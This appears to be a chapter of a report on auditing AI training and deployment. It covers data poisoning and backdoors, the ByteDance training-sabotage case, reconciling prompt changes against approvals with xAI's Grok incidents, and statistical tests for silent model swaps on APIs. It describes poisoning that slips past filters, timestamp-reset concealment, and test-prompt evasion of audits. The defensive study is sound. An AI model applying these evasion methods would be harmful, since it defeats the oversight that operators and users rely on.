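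When a full re-run differs from the record, the two sides can quickly find where the difference begins. Weights that have diverged almost never become identical again, so the two sides can compare the digests at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 100,000 digests, this takes 17 comparisons. A court or arbitrator then has to repeat only the disputed step.

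None of these tests approaches the scale of a frontier training run, which spreads each step over thousands of chips and adds up results that arrive from many machines. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. Banerjee and Aarne list repeatable training as a research direction, not as something developers can already buy. Xia and colleagues do cite a September 2026 project, *OPEN-1B*, whose subtitle calls it a fully auditable training run. For the largest models, the realistic measures today are inexpensive ones, such as keeping digests of code, libraries, data and checkpoints, and logging every intervention.

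### Poisoned data with valid records

Suppose an attacker publishes harmful text on the web, a developer's software collects it, and the data team approves the dataset. The dataset's digest is correct, the training code is the approved code, and a re-run reproduces the recorded weights exactly. Xia and colleagues say their system cannot detect this kind of attack. Among the four cases set out earlier, it looks like an ordinary approved change.

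According to Banerjee and Aarne, someone has already tampered with a model through its training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which he could do without access to DeepSeek's systems. Users could then exploit the text to get past the model's safeguards.

Souly and colleagues (2025), as reported by Banerjee and Aarne, planted a backdoor with just 250 poisoned documents in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant, even though the larger models were trained on far more text. Random inspection is unlikely to find them, since a team that read a million documents from a collection of 87 billion would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing even one of the 250.

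Developers use automatic filters instead, and Banerjee and Aarne work out how good these would have to be. They assume each poisoned document has 1,150 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 documents contain about 287,000. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion in all. The attacker has to publish enough poisoned documents for 250 to get through the filters.

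| Share of poison the filter removes | Documents the attacker needs | Tokens | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Even with the better filter, the attacker's task is manageable. Real filters also remove good text, a drawback not included in the calculation. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of harmless text would discard a trillion tokens here.

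The calculation depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that a result from models of up to 13 billion weights applies to one nearly 400 times larger. The second is that every document has the same small chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who can test documents against the filter may write ones that always pass, and would then need only 250 again. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret and divide knowledge of them among several teams, although they admit that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole pipeline. However, an outside attacker can't control which documents a developer collects and selects, so the attack is less certain than the table suggests.

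Reading the training data more carefully may not reveal tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In other research, a model learned both a trigger and the behaviour it triggers by generalising from examples that contained neither. Testing the finished model for backdoors is a separate task that is also difficult.

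### Tracing data to its source

Records can show where a document came from and where it went, a history called data lineage, though they can't show that the document is harmless. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers keep the web address and collection time of each document from the internet, and log every filter and transformation applied to the data. They also propose treating data from outside vendors with extra suspicion, since vendors have no established way to prove that nobody altered it.

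If an AI model wrote any of the training text, the record should name that model. Researchers have found that a model can pass a trait to another model trained on its text, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait, provided both derive from the same base model. Nobody reading the text would see a problem, so the name of the model that wrote it may be the only clue.

The filters need records too, because an insider who can't add poisoned data to a dataset might weaken the filter that would have caught someone else's poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring more than one person to approve each change to a filter, and regularly planting known bad samples that it should catch. If those samples start getting through, somebody may have tampered with the filter.

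Lineage is most useful after someone discovers a bad source. Suppose a developer learns that a code repository contained poisoned data. The developer can use the source records to find the repository's documents, the transformation log to see which of them survived cleaning and which dataset versions include them, and the data order to find the steps at which the model trained on them. The developer then knows which models are affected and which checkpoint came before the first exposure.

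How much retraining this saves depends on when the poisoned data entered training. Developers usually shuffle the data for the first, longest phase. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random over 100,000 steps, the first will appear on average at around step 400, and hardly any checkpoint will be clean. If the poisoned documents were in the smaller datasets used later for fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the end of the first phase and keep most of the work. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that vetting is weakest for these later datasets, because companies worry about the public web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff and suppliers.

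Source records might also reveal an attack that a filter misses, because a filter typically judges one document at a time. An auditor with the addresses and dates could notice that several thousand documents came from accounts created in the same week. This would work better against an attacker who needs 250,000 documents than against one who needs 250.

### The ByteDance case

In 2024 a research team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, spent months looking for technical faults in its training runs. Former colleagues of an intern on the team say he was sabotaging the runs. Most of the detail comes from a statement they published in October 2026, after he had told his side in a podcast. He admits stopping another intern's jobs about five times in about ten days and disputes the rest, according to 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 16 October 2026), a Chinese news site that compared the two accounts with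 ByteDance's notices. ByteDance dates the interference to June and July 2024, but the colleagues say it began in March.

The first problem they describe arose in a small image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs and relied on a publicly available language model to interpret text. The images came out as coloured noise, and the researcher in charge spent weeks adjusting the training settings and checking the storage system, according to the business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026). The problem went away when he downloaded the language model's weights again. Nobody found out why, but the colleagues now say that somebody had altered the weights.

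From May the failures moved to Goku, a much larger video-generation project. At first its training stopped every day or two. Later it could barely run for two or three hours, and the loss kept jumping. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the system around the clock.

The symptoms looked like failing hardware. Huxiu describes cases in which about one machine in a hundred produced wild numbers, then behaved normally when engineers isolated it for testing. The engineers suspected network switches that dropped data and flaws in the numerical routines of PyTorch, the software library they used for training. Intermittent faults are hard to diagnose because training may recover after a repair for unrelated reasons, a point 凤凰网's report of 13 October 2026 makes about the months of debugging. The colleagues also say that the intern attended the debugging meetings and so knew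 what the team would examine next.

On 30 July a team member examining one machine found that somebody had altered the PyTorch code that loads training data. The machine's login records showed that only its owner and the intern had logged in. The intern told the team's leader that he had wanted to study the code, and the team, lacking direct evidence, did not pursue the matter further that day. On 31 July another colleague found a set of scripts in the intern's personal directory. The team stopped other work to compare them with the failures of the previous months, and the company's security staff then questioned him. ByteDance dismissed him in August.

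According to the statement, the script that installed the changes also restored each altered file's original modification date, owner and permissions, so anyone searching for recently changed files would have missed them. On Linux, a user can reset the modification date with a simple command. The system also records when a file's contents or metadata last changed. This second date is harder to falsify, but someone with administrator rights can do it by changing the machine's clock.

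ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed the intern, who it said had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a research project. It said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that the company called rumours of 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars in losses seriously exaggerated. According to TechNode, ByteDance then sued the intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

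The court awarded ByteDance much less than it had claimed and rejected its demand for an apology. According to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw a ruling that ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. He says the sum equals his three years of wages plus the company's legal costs, so it isn't clear whether the forfeited wages are in addition to the 500,000 yuan. ByteDance appealed. As of 16 October 2026, the appeal was pending and the first judgment had not been published, so no public court finding supports the colleagues' technical allegations.

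### The check that would have found it sooner

If the colleagues' account is right, comparing library digests with those of the official release at the start of every job would have exposed the altered copy of PyTorch. An installation takes up a few gigabytes, which a processor can hash in seconds. The news accounts don't say when PyTorch was altered, but if the change was made when the trouble with Goku began, this check would have caught it on the next job instead of after two months or more.

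Even without the official release, the team could have compared the machines' digests with one another. About a hundred machines were supposed to be running identical software, so a single one with a different digest would have stood out. Engineers who suspect hardware have good reason to make this comparison first, since it takes little effort and can rule out a software difference as the cause.

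The March fault called for the same check on a different file. The language model was public, so the researcher could have compared his copy with the published one before spending weeks on the settings. According to Huxiu, the alteration was in stored outputs that the team had computed with the model, not in the weights. In that case the published digest would not have helped, and the team would have needed one recorded when it computed the outputs. Either way, the team had a warning in March. Replacing the file removed the symptom, but without a digest of the bad copy nobody could show that the two files differed.

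To explain the stopped jobs, the only part he admits, the team needed a log of which account ended each process. Digests would not have explained them. Without such a log, a job that a colleague stopped looks much like one that crashed.

The login records nearly settled who had altered the library on 30 July, but a login shows only that someone was on the machine, and the owner had been on it too. A log of each write to the library's files, and the account that made it, would have linked the alteration to one account.

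The team would have had to keep these records under separate control, because the scripts, according to the colleagues, used administrator rights, which are also enough to edit a local log or list of digests. The team could also have started every job from a fresh, signed copy of the software, so that a change to one machine would have lasted only until the next job began.

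## Matching changes against approvals

A digest comparison can show that the insurer's prompt changed on 14 March, but not whether the change was legitimate. To find out, somebody has to look for the record of the change and its approval. Reconciliation makes this check routine by having a program compare the running state, the change records and the approvals. Staff then have to explain every mismatch.

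### The procedure

The program works through five steps:

1. It asks every server for the digest of each component and the value of each setting.
2. It reads every change record since the last check, and the latest earlier record for each component.
3. It reads the approvals, each with the digest of the content that the reviewer read, the deployment it covers and any expiry date.
4. It links each running component to its latest change record by digest, and each change record to its approval.
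5. It lists whatever doesn't fit, sorted by type of mismatch.

The fourth step comes down to four tests:

```
running digest  = "after" digest of the latest change record?
approval digest = "after" digest of that record?
approval came before the change?
approval covers this deployment, and had not expired?
```

The last three tests apply to every new record, because reading the servers shows their state at only one moment. If someone deployed a new prompt at 02:15 and restored the old one at 02:45, the servers would look normal at 03:00, but the log would contain two changes without approvals. If neither change was logged, the program could still find the unapproved prompt's digest in the conversation records, where it would appear in about 83 conversations at the insurer's average rate.

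Reading the servers can fail too. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, describes tfdrift, a tool that compares cloud systems with their written configuration. At first, tfdrift couldn't scan 80% of the test environment's workspaces (separately managed groups of cloud resources) because files were missing. A report that left them out would have looked clean, so anything that can't be read should count as a mismatch.

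A reading that succeeds but is wrong is worse than one that fails. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for faults in a cloud system, then made one of its tools return empty text instead of real data. The agent's success at detecting incidents fell from 50% to 40%. Their remedy is to check each property in two different ways before drawing a conclusion, such as reading a log through the usual command and also directly on the machine. Across all tasks with a faulty tool, this raised average success from 27.3% to 50%.

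They used an older open-weight model, and current ones may do better, but comparing digests doesn't need a model. The insurer can use the same two-route idea by checking the digest each server reports against those in the conversation records. This guards against accidental faults, but an intruder who controls the server could falsify both.

### What a mismatch can mean

| Mismatch | What it may indicate | Innocent explanations |
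|---|---|---|
| The change has a record but no approval | Someone bypassed review, or misused a deployment account | An emergency repair; a missing ticket number |
| The running content has no change record | A direct edit, or a change by an intruder | A repair by hand; a logging failure; a supplier's automatic update |
| The record and approval agree, but something else is running | A later edit that nobody recorded, or a false record | An unfinished rollout; an old copy in a cache |
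| The approval is for different content | Someone altered the text after review, or reused a genuine approval | A late spelling correction; software that changes line endings |
| The approval came after the change | An attempt to cover up the change | An emergency; two clocks that disagree |
| A running component appears in no reference state | Someone added a tool or a data connection | Temporary logging that an engineer forgot to remove |
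| An approved change never went live | Someone blocked a repair, such as a stricter filter | A failed release; a postponed plan |

Innocent mismatches are common because engineers have good reasons to avoid the official route. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at a major cloud provider for *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* and found three typical situations. When engineers repair a live fault, they use whatever tool is fastest. When they tune performance, they try many values and don't want to write and release code for each. When they debug, they switch on extra logging or dashboards directly. Each mismatch arises because nobody copies the change back into the official configuration.

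Many of these changes still leave a record. Yang and colleagues point out that every tool for managing a cloud system ends up calling the provider's programming interface, and that providers log those calls. A reconciliation program can therefore search the provider's log for changes that the release gateway never handled. This helps with servers, permissions and storage, but usually not with a prompt in a database table, because editing a row is an ordinary database write that doesn't go through the provider's management interface.

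### The insurer's check at 03:00

Suppose the insurer had run this procedure every hour. The table shows part of the result for 03:00 on 14 March, with shortened digests and one harmless mismatch added for comparison.

| Component | Running | Latest change record | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 77ab | 77ab, 20 February | CH-812, for 77ab | Match |
| Search index | 61d0 | 61d0, 14 March, 01:30 | CH-881, for 61d0 | Match |
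| System prompt | 52bf | 52bf, 14 March, 02:10 | None; the last approved text is 9c41 | Recorded, not approved |
| Serving image | b25e on five servers, 7f3a on one | b25e, 12 March | CH-874, for b25e | Approved, not running everywhere |

The prompt passes the first test because the running text matches the log, but it fails the second because there is no approval to compare it with. With hourly checks, a change like this can go unnoticed for at most an hour, or about 167 conversations.

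The odd serving image is the previous version, still running on one server that failed to restart after the release of 12 March. An engineer can confirm this from the restart log in a few minutes.

The insurer can also use the type of mismatch to decide where to look next. Version 32 has a change record, so the insurer can trace the change to release job 7716. If someone had edited the prompt directly in the database, the latest record would still show 9c41, and the insurer would check the database's access logs. If whoever made the change had cited CH-881, a genuine approval from the same night, the program would have found that CH-881 covers 61d0 and not 52bf.

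### Blocking changes or detecting them afterwards

At 02:10, the insurer's release gateway checked for an approval, found none, and released version 32 anyway. If the insurer had set the gateway to block unapproved releases, no customer would have talked to version 32.

Such a check needn't slow anything down. *KYA* (2026) describes a control layer for AI agents that applies four checks to every outside recommendation to change its risk weights. The recommendation needs a valid signature, must not have expired, must not loosen the existing limits and, by default, needs a human operator's approval. The researchers submitted 1,200 recommendations, each designed to fail one check, and none took effect. The slowest check took a median of less than half a millisecond. The test didn't include attempts to get round the checks, so it shows only that they work as designed.

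In *KYA*, operators can let chosen kinds of change skip human approval, but those changes can only tighten the limits. That rule makes sense for numbers but not for prompts, because nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a new sentence makes a model safer. For example, Anthropic's request for shorter answers looked harmless but lowered the model's score on one evaluation.

Blocking covers only changes that go through the gateway, so it would miss a direct edit to the database. It also gives engineers a reason to bypass the gateway, particularly when they need to try 20 values of a setting in an afternoon. An organisation can reduce that pressure by approving a range in advance. For example, the insurer could approve any reply limit between 300 and 500 words, and the hourly check would flag only values outside that range.

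It makes sense to block unapproved changes to weights, prompts, filters and tools, where one change can affect every user at once. It also makes sense to run the hourly check over everything, including the components behind the gateway, so that it also tests whether the blocking works.

Some organisations go further and let software reverse every unapproved change. Yang and colleagues warn about the tools that already do this for cloud systems. They treat the written configuration as correct and overwrite anything that differs from it, which can undo a valid repair and take a service down. For the insurer, going back to version 31 of the prompt would carry little risk, but undoing an unexplained change to the serving software at 03:00 might. (How responders should decide is a separate matter.)

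### Emergency changes

Some repairs can't wait for approval. Suppose the claims assistant starts telling customers at two in the morning that their policies cover flood damage, which they don't, and everyone who can approve a prompt is asleep. An engineer should be able to correct the prompt straight away, under rules like these:

1. The engineer files the change as an emergency, with an incident number, and the gateway lets it through.
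2. The gateway immediately alerts a second person, who has no power to make such changes.
3. The change stays on every hourly report as an open mismatch until someone with authority approves that exact digest or orders its removal.
4. If nobody does either within 24 hours, the matter goes to a senior manager.
5. After approval, the release program issues a new reference state that includes the repair.

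The second rule exists because an intruder can also call a change an emergency. The fourth limits how long an unapproved prompt can run without a senior decision. At the insurer's volume, that limit is about 4,000 conversations. The fifth prevents a common accident, in which the next ordinary release starts from the old configuration and undoes the repair.

A late approval should carry the time the approver gave it. Backdating it would make the emergency look like an ordinary change, and an auditor could no longer see how often staff skip prior approval. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose investigators need to find out, among other things, about emergency fixes and how they were authorised. The insurer could also record a waiver in advance, specifying who may use the emergency route, for which components and for how long.

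The number of emergency changes helps show whether the procedure is working. If 10 of the insurer's roughly 1,500 monthly changes are emergencies, it probably is. If 300 are, either the normal route is too slow or staff are labelling changes as emergencies to avoid review.

### False alarms

Suppose a larger company makes 1,000 changes a day, or 365,000 a year, and one of those 365,000 is unauthorised. A rule that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate changes produces about 3,650 false alarms a year. Even if the rule also catches the unauthorised change, only 1 in 3,651 alarms is genuine. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alarm will spend about 608 hours a year on them, or three and a half months of full-time work. The analyst is unlikely to still be reading carefully by the 3,000th alarm.

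To limit false alarms to one a month, the rule could wrongly flag only about one change in 30,000. An anomaly score measures how unusual a change looks, using details such as the hour, the account and the size of the edit. It is unlikely to be accurate enough, because legitimate changes are often unusual and unauthorised ones can look routine. Version 32, for example, went live at 02:10 through the account that always releases prompts, 40 minutes after an approved change to the search index. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but make the score more likely to miss a change like this.

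Exact matching checks whether an approval exists for this digest, dated before the change, regardless of how the change looks. False alarms come only from emergencies and poor record-keeping. If these affect 0.1% of changes, the larger company gets 365 false alarms a year, or one a day instead of ten. The insurer, with 50 changes a day, would get about 18 a year, compared with about 183 from the 1% rule. Each alarm also shows which document is missing, so it takes less time to resolve.

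Exact matching achieves the 0.1% false alarm rate only if staff reliably record ticket numbers. If they forget the number on 5% of changes, the larger company gets 18,250 false alarms a year, five times as many as under the 1% rule. Having the gateway refuse any release that cites no approval would prevent most of these false alarms, because the engineer would see an error message at once.

Ranking changes by severity is another way to reduce alarms. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes to a test system, of which 8 affected security and 34 were autoscaling, in which software adjusts the number of servers to demand. Alerting only on changes that the tool ranked high or critical cut the alarms from 62 to 17, and a list of expected changes to ignore cut them to 12. The filter caught 7 of the 8 security changes, which is 87.5%, although the paper gives 94%. It missed a change to the version of the software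 that runs a small cloud program because its rules ranked that as medium, though an AI system's auditors would want to know about that sort of change.

The test can't show how many alarms would be false in live use, because 13% of its changes affected security and the real proportion may be closer to one in several hundred thousand. Attackers can also hide changes among those on an ignore list, so these lists should be narrow. The insurer could ignore changes in the number of servers within an approved range, but it should still check what each new server is running.

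Anomaly scores are still useful for choosing which approved changes to review again. Exact matching passes every change with a valid approval, even if the approver was careless or dishonest. If a reviewer rereads the ten approved changes with the highest scores each week, the workload stays fixed even if the scores are poor.

### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

xAI has twice blamed an employee for changing Grok's prompt without approval. In February 2025 users of X noticed an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI let users see Grok's prompts, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".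 The company reversed it once users had pointed it out.

Babuschkin took this as a sign that "the system is working as it should". Letting users see the prompt did work, but by his account one employee could change the live prompt alone, and outsiders raised the alarm.

By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it in the early hours of 14 May. Outsiders were again the first to notice. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document Grok's talk of "white genocide", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a University of Maryland computer scientist, showed Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The replies kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that somebody had hard-coded them (Newsday, 2025).

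The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI gave its explanation nearly two days after the change. The company attributed the change to an unnamed employee, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what had happened to whoever was involved.

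An hourly comparison with approvals would have flagged the change by about 4:15 a.m., an hour after somebody made it. Users noticed the problem quickly only because the replies were absurd. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, Grok's answers might have passed for ordinary bias for weeks.

When a user asked Grok for the offending instruction, it produced what it said was the text, but this is poor evidence because chatbots often invent such things. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes the text with that caution and adds that some people thought the instruction had come through a connected tool rather than the prompt. xAI said it was the prompt, but the doubt is still a good reason to include tools in the reconciliation.

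xAI promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

Less than two months later, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours. xAI presented this as an accident, so it belongs with changes whose effects nobody intended. Because the instructions came in through code, a check on the stored prompt file might have found nothing wrong, but a digest of the complete instructions that the software sent to the model would have differed from the approved digest.

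That month, members of Congress asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place after May (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office).

### Published prompts as an outside check

Publishing the prompt lets people who don't answer to the company look for unapproved changes. The AI Futures Project argues that the prompt is the easiest place for a rogue employee or an impulsive chief executive to bias a model, and that nobody could do so unnoticed if the prompt were public. Publication matters most where the person who changes the prompt can also approve the change, because the company would then find nothing wrong when it reconciled changes against approvals.

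The July incident exposed a gap in this argument. One of the lines xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Willison, a software developer who follows these prompts closely, urged the company to publish each prompt automatically when it goes live.

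In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published their system prompts. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes to them. The published text leaves out some tool descriptions, and the arrangement doesn't cover customers who use the models through the API.

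xAI seems to have let its promise lapse. Its prompt repository was still public in September 2026, but xAI's own listing gives the last update as 18 November 2025, while several of the company's other repositories had updates from August or September 2026. The prompt could in theory have stayed the same for ten months. That is unlikely, because *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that outsiders have extracted from chatbots, was by April 2026 listing one for a newer version, Grok 4.2. In the same month Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat systems. xAI did release the code of its programming assistant, Grok Build, in July 2026, including the system prompt, but as a single upload with no history of earlier changes.

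Outsiders can't currently prove that a published prompt is the one a company runs. They can ask the chatbot to recite its instructions and compare the two texts, but the chatbot may refuse, leave parts out or make something up. When a user reported that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy wouldn't reveal its prompt, Willison first took this as deliberate secrecy. He later added that a display fault might explain it, or that Grok might have searched the web and found the prompt for another version of Grok.

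Even a proven match would leave other controls unchecked. The Decoder reports that after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok still gave softer answers about Musk and Trump in April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training, a filter or ordinary variation between answers could have caused this.

The AI Futures Project relies on the law to keep companies honest. A company that published one prompt and secretly ran another would be lying to its customers and investors, and protected whistleblowers could expose it. This is a reasonable deterrent against deliberate deception, which several employees would have to know about, but it does much less about a published prompt that has gone out of date.

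A technical proof would need a hardware-signed statement that includes the digest of the running prompt, so that anyone could compare that digest with the digest of the published text. A simpler option is for the insurer to let its outside auditor read the running prompt directly from the servers, at times the auditor chooses, and compare it with the approvals in the auditor's own copy of the log.

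## Testing for changes that left no record

If the insurer calls its supplier's model over the internet, it depends on the supplier's records of the weights, which may be incomplete or false. The insurer or its auditor can still send the model the same prompts as last month. If the answers differ, something has changed, whether or not anybody recorded it.

To check whether a model has changed, an auditor needs many answers from each period and a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Checking that the text stays the same is unreliable, even with the randomness in the model's choice of words switched off. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this on two models with 100 queries in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy, probably because of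 differences in hardware and serving software.

### A statistic and a worked example

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe one of the simplest such tests. They send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token in reply, and record the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest tokens. They repeat this several times in each period. If a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens, the statistic is

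```
S = ( |a_1 - b_1| + ... + |a_n - b_n| ) / n
```

Suppose the insurer stored four replies in February, collects four more today, and follows two tokens.

| Token | February | Average | Today | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | -0.50, -0.52, -0.49, -0.51 | -0.505 | -0.58, -0.60, -0.57, -0.59 | -0.585 | 0.080 |
| "The" | -1.20, -1.17, -1.22, -1.19 | -1.195 | -1.05, -1.03, -1.07, -1.05 | -1.050 | 0.145 |

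S is the average of the two differences, 0.1125. To judge whether that is large, the insurer pools the eight replies and divides them into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.1125. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, which is below the usual threshold of 5%.

Four replies per period are too few for routine monitoring. A test run every hour with a 5% threshold would give about 440 false alarms a year, and the insurer couldn't lower the threshold much because the p-value can't fall below 2.9% with eight replies in total. With ten replies per period, there are 184,756 ways to divide the twenty replies into two equal groups, so the insurer could set a far stricter threshold.

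The figures vary within each period because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly affect a reply. The test allows for this variation if it is about the same in both periods. If the supplier moves to a different type of chip between the two periods, the test may report a change even though the weights are identical.

### Small changes and commercial services

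To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues altered five models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights in 290 ways, by training them further, deleting weights or adding random noise. Each test compared two sets of ten replies. An altered model scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test could detect a single step of ordinary further training, but it did worse with LoRA, which adjusts a model through a small set of added weights. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

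The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one particular model) every hour for more than four months. They set a high alarm threshold, 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual score, and still found 37 suspected changes, though nobody outside the companies knows how many were real. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

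Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a test that works without them. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. With randomness switched off, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts tiny rounding differences make it switch between the two. Even a small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token each time.

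The researchers find such prompts by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. This worked on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. One prompt isn't enough for a reliable test, because even with a perfect tie, three replies agree by chance a quarter of the time. Their standard test uses five prompts, and the replies to all five would agree in this way only about once in a thousand tests.

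In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the provider redirected requests from a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. Two others may reflect a similar swap. The trial is stronger evidence that the method can detect a complete model replacement than that it can detect subtle tampering in live use.

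### Partial substitution and honest variation

Much of this research began with the worry that a provider might bill for one model and serve a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the basic method for openly published models, where the auditor can run a genuine copy. They compare a set of answers A from the genuine copy with a set B from the provider:

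```
MMD = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B)
      - 2 x (average similarity between A and B)
```

A test by Gao and colleagues can detect an unrecorded change by comparing a model's answers with those of a reference copy given the same prompts. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then averages the similarity of pairs within each set and of pairs across the two sets, adds the two within-set averages, and subtracts twice the cross-set average. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints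 for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, it flagged 11 as different from the reference versions.

That detection rate applies only when every answer comes from the altered model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the compressed model, the test detected the change only about 5% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms. They also trained classifiers to recognise a compressed model by its style, but these did no better than chance. A dishonest provider could defeat a fixed set of test prompts more simply, by recognising them and sending only those to the genuine model. An insider who tampers with a model could do the same, so the auditor should keep the prompts secret and make them look like ordinary traffic.

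Honest providers choose how randomly the model picks its words, penalise repetition and add default system prompts, usually without documenting any of it. An auditor who compares answers with a single reference configuration can mistake these choices for substitution, but widening the threshold to allow for all of them may leave the test unable to detect anything.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Serving choices tend to shift the whole batch of answers, so the researchers first correct for this shift, then count the answers that are still highly unusual. They set the threshold by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one setting, the test raised an alarm at eight unusual answers out of 200.

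The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints classed as honest. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of requests with another model.

| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
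| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |

The previous release is the most relevant substitute when testing for tampering, because an intruder would probably start from the genuine model and change as little as possible. A provider who wants to save money picks a cheaper model, which tends to write differently. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the 69% to 93% but left the 0% unchanged.

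The auditor's work is much easier if the provider cooperates. In the method from *DiFR* (2025), the provider's model and a trusted reference copy use the same random seed, so the auditor can compare individual tokens instead of whole distributions.

### Prompts, filters and intermittent faults

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the conclusions of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the models and the software around them. They recommend continuous automated monitoring of API behaviour and configuration drift, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

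Monitoring behaviour alone is a weak way to detect changes to prompts and filters. Suppose someone adds an unapproved line to the insurer's prompt, instructing the assistant to discourage claims for storm damage. The assistant's reply to "x" might hardly change. Similarly, a filter that blocks certain questions has no effect on the questions it lets through. The insurer would need a separate set of test questions on subjects where a change could do harm, such as storm damage, disputed claims and complaints. Even then, it would miss changes that affect only subjects nobody thought to include.

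The experiments offer little guidance on how often such changes would escape detection. In both studies by Chauvin and colleagues, all the controlled changes were to weights, not to prompts or filters. Mei and colleagues tested one provider that openly adds its own system prompt, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. A broad prompt change can therefore be easy to detect, but the test result doesn't distinguish it from a substituted model.

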